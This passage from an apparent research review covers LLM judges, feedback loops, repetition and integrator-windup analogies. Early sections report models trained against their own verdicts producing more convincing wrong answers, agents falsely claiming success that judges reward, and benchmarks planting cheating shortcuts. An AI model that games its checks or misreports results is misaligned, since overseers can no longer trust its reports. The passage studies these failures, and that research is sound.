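Some evidence suggests that stronger judges are harder to mislead. In Xu's larger set of clips, a false log raised GPT-5.4-mini's false acceptance rate only from 12% to 14%, and it had no effect on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5 in smaller tests. These models were no better than Qwen3-VL-8B at judging the frames alone, so their advantage came from not relying on the log. Similarly, *Gaming the Judge* found that models with stronger visual reasoning were harder to mislead. The judges' success at catching cheating in *EvilGenie* also supports this, though it rests on only 12 cases.

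Size alone was not enough in Zhou's experiment. Zhou gave other judges the wrong answers that Qwen3-4B produced before and after training against its own verdicts:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

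The new errors were more convincing even to judge models from other companies, and more than half still got through when all three judges had to agree. The judges also became much worse at separating right from wrong. Discrimination, or J, is 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. For the three judges together, it fell from 0.31 to 0.09, where zero means the verdict carries no information. None of the judges was a leading model, so the experiment does not settle how well a stronger one would do.

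*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines agents that wrongly report success. Even judges given the full task specification scored at most 0.65 on customer-service tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reasoning models did no better, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 0.57 and o3-mini 0.55. The judges also tended to rate agents that admitted failure below agents that failed but claimed success, which would reward false claims in a repair loop.

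Agreement between strong judges is also weak evidence that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants tempting shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. A human reviewer checked 23 of the harder cases where they agreed and supported their verdict in only 18. Tuning a judge on a few examples can create similar false confidence. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with human labels on 80% of the cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set.

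A strong judge can also adopt a weak judge's errors when it sees the weak judge's verdict. Many systems run a check that takes little compute during the work and a better one at the end. When Xu added the 8B model's verdict to the log, the 32B judge's false acceptance rate rose from 25% to 69%.

The most effective change in Zhou's study was to make the judge more independent. A judge asked to recompute a solution it had already seen accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but the same model accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. This works for mathematics problems that have a single final answer and that the judge can solve. Two correct patches for a large program may look completely different, so a judge of code needs evidence from running the code.

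## How models turn correct feedback into revisions

A loop can fail even if its checker never makes a mistake, because the reviser may respond poorly to correct feedback. Most experiments cannot separate this problem from faulty feedback. Jiang and colleagues designed their study, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, to separate the two by using writing tasks that a short program can check completely.

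### Nineteen models with a perfect checker

The study uses three families of tasks, each with 480 cases. Exact-length tasks require a text with a set number of words, between 10 and 500, that contains three to five given words or phrases. Lexical tasks require certain words to appear, usually at set positions or at the ends of sentences. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

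After every draft, the program listed everything that was still wrong. For an exact-length task, it gave the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The model saw all its earlier drafts and had up to eight revisions. The run ended as soon as a draft met every requirement, so later revisions could not damage a correct draft. The table gives the share of cases solved by nine of the 19 models.

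| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, after revision | Lexical, after revision | Compositional, after revision | Mean after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
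| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 29.6% | 34.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The two strongest models solved almost every task within a few rounds of exact feedback, although their first drafts rarely succeeded on exact-length tasks. Other models received the same kind of feedback but still failed most exact-length tasks. The ranking also depends on the task. Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen3.7 Plus by 45 percentage points on exact-length tasks but trailed it by more than 22 points on lexical tasks.

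On exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29% of its unsolved cases in the first round, then 45%, 58% and 75% of the remaining cases in the next three rounds. A constant correction rate cannot produce this rise, and a mixture of easy and hard cases would make the rate fall. The rate probably rose because a failed revision can still bring a text closer to the required length. A text cut from 30 words too long to 3 words too long is still wrong, but it is easier to fix. On lexical tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell instead, from 10% in the first round to 7%, 5% and 2% in the next three.

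### Different revisers with the same drafts

Some models might succeed more often only because their first drafts are closer to the target. To test this, the researchers swapped drafts between Llama 3.1 8B and three other models on 240 exact-length cases.

| Other model | Llama's drafts, revised by Llama | Llama's drafts, revised by the other model | Other model's drafts, revised by Llama | Other model's drafts, revised by itself |
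|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2% | 17.1% | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% | 33.8% | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2% | 12.9% | 85.4% | 8.3% |

Given identical drafts, Llama outperformed the other models by 42 to 77 points, so its first drafts cannot explain its success. It did slightly better with the other models' drafts than with its own, though that difference could be due to chance.

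### Response curves as measured loop gain

Jiang and colleagues then measured how much models changed a text's length in response to a request. They kept each text fixed and changed only the target length, so that the feedback asked the model to add or delete 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. For each of the 12 requests, they recorded the median change in word count over 24 texts. They repeated the measurements on 48 other texts and found similar patterns for all ten model versions tested.

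The resulting response curve plots the actual change against the requested change. A perfect reviser would follow the diagonal. The loop gain k at any point is the actual change divided by the requested change, which is the slope of the line from the origin to that point.

A real curve bends, so the gain depends on the error. Writing k(e) for the gain at error e, the next error is

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k(eₜ))·eₜ

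With a constant gain, the error follows one of the paths shown earlier. Two hypothetical revisers show what can happen when the gain varies. Both start with a text that is 16 words too long. A negative error means the text is too short.

| Reviser | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 1.5 times the requested change when deleting, but half when adding | 16 | −8 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
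| Makes half the requested change, but ignores requests of 10 words or fewer | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The reviser that ignores small requests has what engineers call a dead zone, a range of inputs that produces no response. Its loop settles on a wrong answer, as a loop with a biased sensor does. But a biased sensor would report no error, while this checker keeps reporting 8 excess words, so the surrounding program can detect that the loop is stuck.

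The reviser that over-corrects only deletions overshoots once and then approaches the target from below, so its errors do not keep alternating. If a model over-corrects in both directions, its errors do alternate. With a gain of k₋ for deletions and k₊ for additions, two rounds multiply the error by

(k₋ − 1)·(k₊ − 1)

Suppose that k₋ is 2.5 and k₊ is 1.4. A text that is 10 words too long becomes 15 words too short, then 6 too long, then 9 too short. Every deletion makes the error larger, but each pair of rounds multiplies the error by 0.6, so the loop can converge even when the gain in one direction is above 2.

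Real curves resemble both rows of the table. Qwen3 32B's uneven response to deletions and additions is like the first row. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a wide dead zone, like the second, with a median change of zero for nine of the 12 requests. The exceptions were requests to delete 20 or 50 words or to add 50.

Gemma 2 9B stayed fairly close to the diagonal in both directions but solved only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks. One reason is that the curve shows the median edit, and individual edits vary around it. In full runs, Gemma's edits differed from the curve's predictions by 8.5 words on average. A gain near 1 brings the typical edit close to the target, but the model must hit the target exactly and keep the required phrases.

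The curves were weak predictors of full runs for other models too. Across nine model versions, predictions from each model's own curve were off by an average of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a single curve shared by all. For six of the nine, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve. The curves came from isolated revisions, while a full run adds earlier drafts and feedback to the prompt. Measuring gain this way can help diagnose a reviser's faults, but it doesn't yet predict where a loop will end up.

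### How training and scale changed the response

The researchers compared two models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Readers can use the study's published rates to sort the edits by loop gain. A gain between 0 and 2 means the edit went in the right direction without making the error larger.

| Model | Wrong direction (k below 0) | No change (k = 0) | k from 0 to 2 | k above 2 |
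|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before tuning | 23% | 46% | 3% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after tuning | 4% | 6% | 73% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B, before tuning | 25% | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B, after tuning | 3% | 50% | 36% | 11% |

Before tuning, Llama almost never made a useful edit. Even when it changed the length in the right direction, it usually overshot by more than the original error. Tuning corrected most of this. After tuning, Qwen also made fewer harmful edits, but it left the length unchanged half the time. Tuned Qwen was therefore less likely than tuned Llama to make an error worse, but it left many errors uncorrected and solved only 9.6% of the exact-length tasks, against Llama's 79.4%.

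Qwen often failed to act on the feedback even though it had the relevant information. A simple classifier trained on the tuned Qwen model's internal activity could tell with 88% accuracy whether a text was too long or too short, which is unsurprising because the feedback states this directly. But the model changed the length in the right direction in only 47% of the response tests. The classifier's accuracy does not show that the model used this information when writing.

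Larger models did not always have better response curves. Among five Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B, success on exact-length tasks rose steadily with size, from 1.5% to 30.0%, but the curves did not move steadily toward the diagonal. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 70B model was better than the 8B model on exact length but worse on the other two kinds of task.

### Failed runs return to earlier outputs

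Most failed runs produced at least one draft that was identical, character for character, to an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues classified how 12,170 such failures ended:

| End of the failed run | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same draft three times in a row | 55% | 49% | 71% |
| Repeating cycle of two to four drafts | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| An earlier repeat, but neither pattern at the end | 16% | 21% | 11% |
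| No repeated draft | 15% | 21% | 10% |

In these loops, models got stuck on one draft four to nine times as often as they cycled between several.

Runs with more repeats were also less likely to recover. The researchers examined 6,274 exact-length runs that were still unsolved after four revisions, controlling for differences such as the size of the remaining error. Their estimate implies that if a run with no repeats had a 50% chance of recovering by the eighth revision, an otherwise similar run made up entirely of repeats would have less than a 5% chance. This is a correlation, and whatever prevents the model from solving the task may also cause the repetition.

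More rounds of revision rarely helped. The researchers continued 144 failed runs up to a limit of 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B produced ten of those successes, and it had still been improving at the eighth revision. Another 19 runs stopped because the dialogue no longer fit in the model's input.

### Removing the earlier dialogue

A model that repeats itself may be copying the failed drafts in its prompt. To test the effect of that history, the researchers took exact-length runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice, once with the whole dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and the current feedback.

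Removing the earlier dialogue made the models more likely to write a new draft instead of repeating an earlier one, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Their edits also went in the right direction more often. But most runs still failed. Final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM, and one statistical test could not rule out chance for Llama's gain (p = 0.06).

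A smaller test of 60 GLM runs on other tasks varied how much of the dialogue history remained. The share of runs that escaped repetition rose from 10% with the full dialogue to 25% with the last two rounds, 52% with only the last round and 67% with no history, but the final success rate never exceeded 5%.

Results varied across other models and tasks. In nine combinations of model and task, removing the dialogue changed the escape rate by between −61 and +36 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that keeping the dialogue can either help or hinder escape, but much of the apparent benefit came from the test's design. Some runs had repeated their initial draft at the first revision. Deleting the dialogue then recreated the prompt that had just produced the repeat, and 199 of 209 such runs repeated the draft again. Without these cases, removing the dialogue increased escape in seven of the nine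 combinations, and Qwen3 14B's 32-point fall on one task became a 13-point rise.

### Critiques written with the right answer

Word counts are a narrow test of whether models can use feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models use critiques of their answers to reasoning and factual questions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique using the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer if the critique revealed it. The model being tested saw all its earlier attempts and critiques, and had up to ten rounds of revision.

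Llama 4 Maverick did much better with detailed critiques than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The difference was about 27 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, where it reached 73.3% with critiques, and about 11 points on GPQA.

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and all the solvers leveled off below the accuracy they could have reached by using every sound critique. Even the best solvers remained 15 to 25 points below that level on AIME, or about five to eight of its 30 problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

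On multiple-choice questions, the solvers often returned to the same one or two options after the critic had rejected them. A solver that crossed off each rejected answer would solve any four-option question by its fourth attempt. Returning to rejected options is like a dead zone in reasoning, because the critic reports an error and the solver does not try a new answer.

The researchers used o4-mini to classify the errors that remained in the two Claude 3.7 solvers after ten rounds. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the task and solver, to resistance to clear and accurate feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. But "resistance" may be a misleading name, since a solver can fail to apply feedback simply because it lacks the skill. When models had to multiply numbers under the unfamiliar rules of base 16, none exceeded 20% accuracy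 even after ten rounds, whereas both Claude models came close to 100% on ordinary five-digit multiplication.

Making the answers more random in each round helped little. A stronger method, which generated 25 answers and discarded those the critic had already rejected, improved accuracy but did not close the gap. The team found no clear link between resistance and a model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a few impossible questions are unlikely to have caused the whole effect.

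The solvers in *Feedback Friction* date from early 2025 or before. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 got near-perfect word-count results, so some newer models can follow exact instructions over several rounds. This doesn't show how well they would use a critique of their reasoning, because such a critique rarely specifies exactly what to change.

### Repeated rewriting without a target

In many loops, nobody can state the error as a number, but researchers can still measure how much the text changes in each round. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, did this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Similar texts have similar embeddings, and a similarity score of 1 means the embeddings match.

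The framework has three kinds of loop. A contractive loop settles in one region of meaning, an oscillatory loop alternates between several, and an exploratory loop keeps moving without settling. Tacheny gave one 8B DeepSeek model a sentence about the power of music and ran two loops of 50 rounds, each with a different prompt. The first prompt was to make the wording more natural while keeping exactly the same meaning. The second was to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

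| Measure | Repeated paraphrase | Repeated negation |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the previous text | above 0.85 | below 0.5 |
| Similarity to the original sentence | about 0.75 | below 0.2 |
| Stable regions found | 1 to 5, depending on the settings | none |

The meaning drifted in the second loop, probably because each summary and abstract rewrite lost or added something. If each negation had been exact, the loop might have alternated between two meanings, since negating a claim twice restores it. This drift is not divergence in the strict sense, because the loop had no target and so no error that could grow.

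The word "contractive" has a looser meaning here than in mathematics, where a contraction brings any two starting points closer together. Tacheny used only one starting sentence, so the experiment could not test this. The paraphrases kept changing within a limited range of meaning, and the steps did not shrink toward zero as the edits to scientific abstracts did in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*

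The content also changed. The original sentence described music connecting people across cultures and generations. By the 50th round, "generations" had become "time zones", and the sentence also mentioned a shared emotional experience. A text can therefore stay in a region that measures as stable while losing a detail that the model was prompted to preserve. The experiment illustrates how much the prompt can matter, but it used only one model and one sentence, so it doesn't establish a general law.

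Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied paraphrasing on a larger scale and found that the wording oscillated. They had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds and compared the wording of every pair of rounds. Each new version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. For example, GPT-4o-mini called the Senate filibuster a "safeguard" against "dominating" the minority in one round, a "protection" against "overpowering" it in the next, and then a "safeguard" against "dominating" it again.

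The pattern continued when the researchers switched between prompts or models, and it also appeared in translation and text polishing. The researchers attribute this to the tasks being reversible, since the original text is also a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. As the rounds progressed, the models could predict the previous version from the new one almost as easily as the reverse. The result is compatible with Tacheny's because a sentence can alternate between two wordings while its meaning barely changes.

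A text can also improve as it settles. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 polished 50 abstracts at temperature zero, and all of them reached an exact fixed point, after an average of 2.6 rounds. A Gemini model compared the original, first revision and final version of ten abstracts and preferred the final version every time. The study rightly measured quality separately from stability, but it didn't use human readers.

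### Why text that stops changing need not be correct

In the simplest control loop, stopping does imply success. If the sensor is accurate and the error stays the same for another round, then

(1 − k)·e = e, so k·e = 0

If the gain is constant and nonzero, revisions stop only when the error e is zero. A language model's gain may be zero at some wrong answers, as in the dead zones of the response curves, so the model may stop revising while its answer is still wrong.

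In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, review and repair short C++ programs for up to 100 rounds. The models saw only the current code, with no tests or record of earlier changes. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each version was correct.

When Gemini made one edit at a time, with no random sampling, some programs stopped changing because the model reported no bugs. Others stopped changing even though the model still reported a bug. In one case, it described a misplaced "break" statement and then replaced the faulty lines with identical ones. In others, it tried to replace code that did not exist in the file, so the edit had no effect.

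Other programs entered cycles. In one, Gemini wrote that a length should be "l - k + 1", but its edit changed that expression to "l - k". In the next round, it criticized "l - k + 1" and then restored it. Some cycles alternated between correct and incorrect code, so the final result depended on whether the revisions stopped after an odd or even number of rounds.

Gemini also did more harm than good when it started from correct programs and made one edit at a time. In each round, it broke 29% of the programs that were correct and fixed 6% of those that were not. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would fall to about 17%. Rewriting the whole file produced fewer and shorter cycles, possibly because the model could keep all parts of the program consistent. These small models worked without tests, so the rates are weak evidence about current coding agents.

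Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a way to suppress Qwen's edits. They compared the model's internal activity on programs it confidently judged faulty with its activity on programs it confidently judged correct, then subtracted part of the difference while the model worked. This stopped the edits entirely, so all the correct programs stayed correct and none of the faulty ones improved.

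## Failed attempts in the context and integrator windup

When an agent fails and tries again, the surrounding program usually leaves the failed attempt in the prompt. This can help, because the agent can see the error message and what it has already tried, but it can also make the agent more likely to repeat the mistake. Controllers have a similar weakness, called integrator windup, for which engineers have standard remedies.

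### How a controller winds up

A controller that responds only to the latest error can settle short of its target. Suppose the target is 1 and each round's output is half of the previous round's error. The output settles at 1/3, where the error is 2/3 and half of that is 1/3 again. Integral action removes this gap by basing the output on the sum of all past errors. The sum keeps growing until the error is zero.

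Now suppose the controller's command is half of the summed error, and the actuator can deliver any output from 0 to 2. For the first five rounds, an obstacle holds the output at 0. Each round adds an error of 1 to the sum, so the command reaches 2.5. When the obstacle disappears, the output jumps to 2, twice the target. The sum falls only as the overshoot produces negative errors.

| Remedy | Stored command at release | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
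|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Clamping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Back-calculation | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A reset sets the sum to zero at release, so the output approaches 1 from below. Clamping stops adding errors whenever the actuator fails to deliver the command. Here it froze the sum after the first round, and the controller resumed with a command of 0.5. Back-calculation keeps adding errors but also subtracts a multiple of the undelivered output. With s for the sum, e for the error, u for the command and v for what the actuator delivers, the rule is

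sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + eₜ − K·(uₜ − vₜ)

The table uses K = 1, which happens to hold the stored command near the target. With K = 0.5, the command would have reached 1.53 by release and the output would have overshot. Clamping and back-calculation both require the controller to have information about what the actuator delivered.

Sarhadi (2026) reviews these old remedies in *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation*, then adapts two for an underwater vehicle. Sarhadi also points out that a controller without an integrator can wind up if the system is slow or unstable. Windup in this broader sense is an inconsistency between a controller's output and its internal state when the actuator reaches a limit.

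### The proposed parallel

An agent's transcript records its actions and their results, and the program feeds it back to the model at every step. If the agent calls a server five times while it is down, all five calls and their error messages stay in the transcript. After the server recovers, they may still lead the agent to avoid it or to continue with a bad workaround. The transcript corresponds to the integrator's sum, the server to the blocked actuator, and the agent's behavior after the recovery to the overshoot.

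*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that failed runs usually built up longer prompts than successful ones, because failed commands and edits add error messages and abandoned patches. There were exceptions, such as a Gemma model that averaged 82,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in successful runs and 72,300 in failed ones. A long prompt may simply reflect a hard task, so the parallel with integrator windup also needs evidence that old failures make later actions worse.

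### When a failed call invites a repeat

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this effect in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to call tools in a simulated office, for example to find a contact or create a calendar event. Gumaan took a correct call and introduced a typical mistake, such as a missing argument or a misspelled tool name, then compared the model's probability of writing that faulty call before and after adding the call and a genuine error message to the transcript.

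The log-probability of the exact call rose by 17.38 nats on average. Each nat multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.72, so an increase of this size multiplies it by about 35 million. The factor is so large because the call, which is about 17 tokens long, was extremely improbable to begin with. Per token, the increase was about 1.03 nats, a factor of 2.8.

Other measures are easier to interpret. The failed call's share of probability among four candidate calls, including the correct one, rose from 6% to 54%. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly on an average of 19% of items, up from 0% before the failure. The three SmolLM2 models repeated it on 27% to 43% of items, Qwen2.5-0.5B on 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on none.

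To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with the neutral reply "Call recorned." The failed call still became 14.5 nats more likely, so the presence of its text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Reporting the failure added the other 2.8 nats. In a second test, on program repair, real Python error messages slightly reduced the probability of repeating the faulty program, which suggests these models could sometimes use the message, but copying raised that probability many times more.

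Changing the message made little difference. Neither a one-word error category nor a detailed hint naming the right argument had a measurable effect, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by 0.07 nats. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong lowered the log-probability by 13.2 nats. Replacing it with the note "attempt 1 failed" worked about as well, so the benefit came from removing the text of the call.

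Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 tasks with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task.

| What happened after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript kept the call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A description replaced the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
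| The program deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| The program kept the step but blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |

Deleting the failed step caused by far the most repetition because it restored the prompt that had produced the failure, and greedy decoding then produced the same call again. Random sampling might have produced a different one.

Recording a failure encouraged repetition in the main experiment but discouraged it in the free runs, and the difference is who chose the failed call. In the main experiment, Gumaan wrote the faulty calls, and none of the models would have produced them under greedy decoding. In the free runs, the failed calls were the model's own first choices, and keeping the record reduced repeats from 80% to 31%. A recorded failure can therefore lead a model to make a mistake it would not otherwise have made, even though it can also discourage the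 model from repeating its own mistakes. The first effect matters most when the failed attempt came from another model or from an unlucky random sample.

Blocking exact repeats did not change the number of solved tasks, while the instruction raised it without a clear effect on repetition. These differences are rough, since they come from only 24 tasks and one very small model, but they show that escaping a loop and solving the task are separate problems.

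### Errors that lead to more errors

Old mistakes can also lower accuracy even when the model doesn't repeat them exactly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, so an old error did not automatically make later turns wrong.

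The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the prompt. Larger models mostly avoided that loss. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Models are trained to continue text plausibly, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

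Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which reason at length before answering, did not have this problem. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to get the task right rather than to continue the pattern.

Reasoning protects a model less when the prompt directs its attention to the failed attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and asked them to check each before writing their own. Capable models solved these problems only some of the time. The table shows results averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

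| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

Accuracy still fell substantially on most of the benchmarks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it, so missing the error was only part of the problem. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even in runs where it had correctly rejected the draft on its own. In the Game of 24, the researchers represented each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after seeing the wrong draft were closer to it than solutions written without it, so the models were reusing its structure.

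The effect can build up over a refinement loop. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its latest answer, its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote over independent answers became steadily more accurate. The previous answer was correct in some of these rounds, so the decline reflects the net effect of correct and incorrect drafts.

### Which effects remain in newer models

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lose only 2 to 3 points in the table, and the four sets contain just 60 problems. The Gemini figures need some caution because the paper reports identical results for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the sets. Still, a wrong draft clearly hurts strong reasoning models much less than it hurts the smaller open models. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on exact-length writing also support this, since its correction rate rose even though all its failed drafts remained in the prompt.

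In 2026, models still perform worse when a conversation reveals a task gradually. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on 627 instructions, given either all at once or in pieces over several turns. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instructions lowered the average score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.224 for the older Qwen3-14B. Models in such conversations often answer too early and then build on those answers.

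To see how much the models' earlier replies contributed, Li and colleagues replayed each conversation with every reply but the last replaced by the word "Acknowledged." The average score rose by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions. This small average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose most on function-calling tasks, by 0.223, and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks.

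Some of these reversals may be random, since models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. However, a smaller control with Qwen3-14B supports a real effect: on 40 selected conversations, replacing the earlier replies raised the score by 0.358 more than only regenerating the last answer. The researchers did not run this control on the two newest models.

The cause is also in dispute. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, and adds a second model that rewrites unclear requests. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, instead trained models to respond to a gradually revealed task as they would to the complete one. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Since training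 can remove most of the loss, having a history does not make it unavoidable.

The copying that Gumaan found has not been measured in models larger than those tested. Within a family, the effect was weaker in larger models, and a line fitted to all six results would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan rejects that extrapolation because leaving out one model at a time shifts the estimate to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion.

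### Declining returns and repeated actions

Debugging loops usually achieve less with every attempt. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested 18 models on the HumanEval programming problems and fitted the effectiveness of successive debugging attempts to an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀·e^(−λt)

E₀ is the initial effectiveness, t is the number of debugging attempts, and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts, which is about 0.5 attempts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The curve fitted most models well but GPT-4 poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too few points to fit. HumanEval is therefore too easy to show how current models behave in long debugging sessions.

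Declining returns do not prove that the transcript is harmful. As with mixed difficulty in the two-rate model, the yield would fall even if each attempt started fresh. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, illustrates how easily the two explanations can be confused. Yang's model gives an agent a success probability of p₀ on its first attempt and a lower probability, p₁, on every attempt made with a failure in the prompt. The probability of success within n attempts is then

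1 − (1 − p₀)·(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻¹

One coding agent solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts with a constant success rate would have reached 98.6%. Yang's formula matches the actual result if p₁ is 11.3%, but it has two adjustable numbers and only two results to match, so the close fit doesn't test the theory. Another agent, USEagent, made five attempts with no earlier failures in the prompt. It solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, while independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. Yang attributes this larger shortfall to differences in task difficulty, which could equally explain the first agent's shortfall.

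Repeated actions are more direct evidence of a stuck agent. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and looked for cases where earlier mistakes led the agent to repeat itself or misjudge its progress. They estimated that these patterns accounted for roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on AlfWorld. These estimates are judgments about existing records, and the study did not include a comparison with the earlier mistakes removed.

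*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) studied loops using a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others. In simulation, GPT-4o chose which part to move and received a description of the result. The researchers randomly reversed some of these reports. GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23% of trials when the reports were accurate and in about two-thirds of trials when 40% of them were reversed.

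False information improved performance, apparently because it broke up repetitive behavior. Trials with repeated sequences of three or more actions were less likely to succeed, and these loops were least common at the same 40% noise level. The experiment had only 30 trials per noise level and used GPT-4o, an old model. A better agent would vary its actions without false reports, but the result fits Gumaan's finding that an unchanged prompt tends to produce the same action.

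### Where the windup analogy fails

An integrator adds signed errors, so an error of −1 cancels an error of +1. In the simulation, overshooting therefore reduces the stored command, and the controller recovers by itself. A success in an agent's transcript doesn't cancel the earlier failures, which stay in the prompt until the program removes them or they no longer fit.

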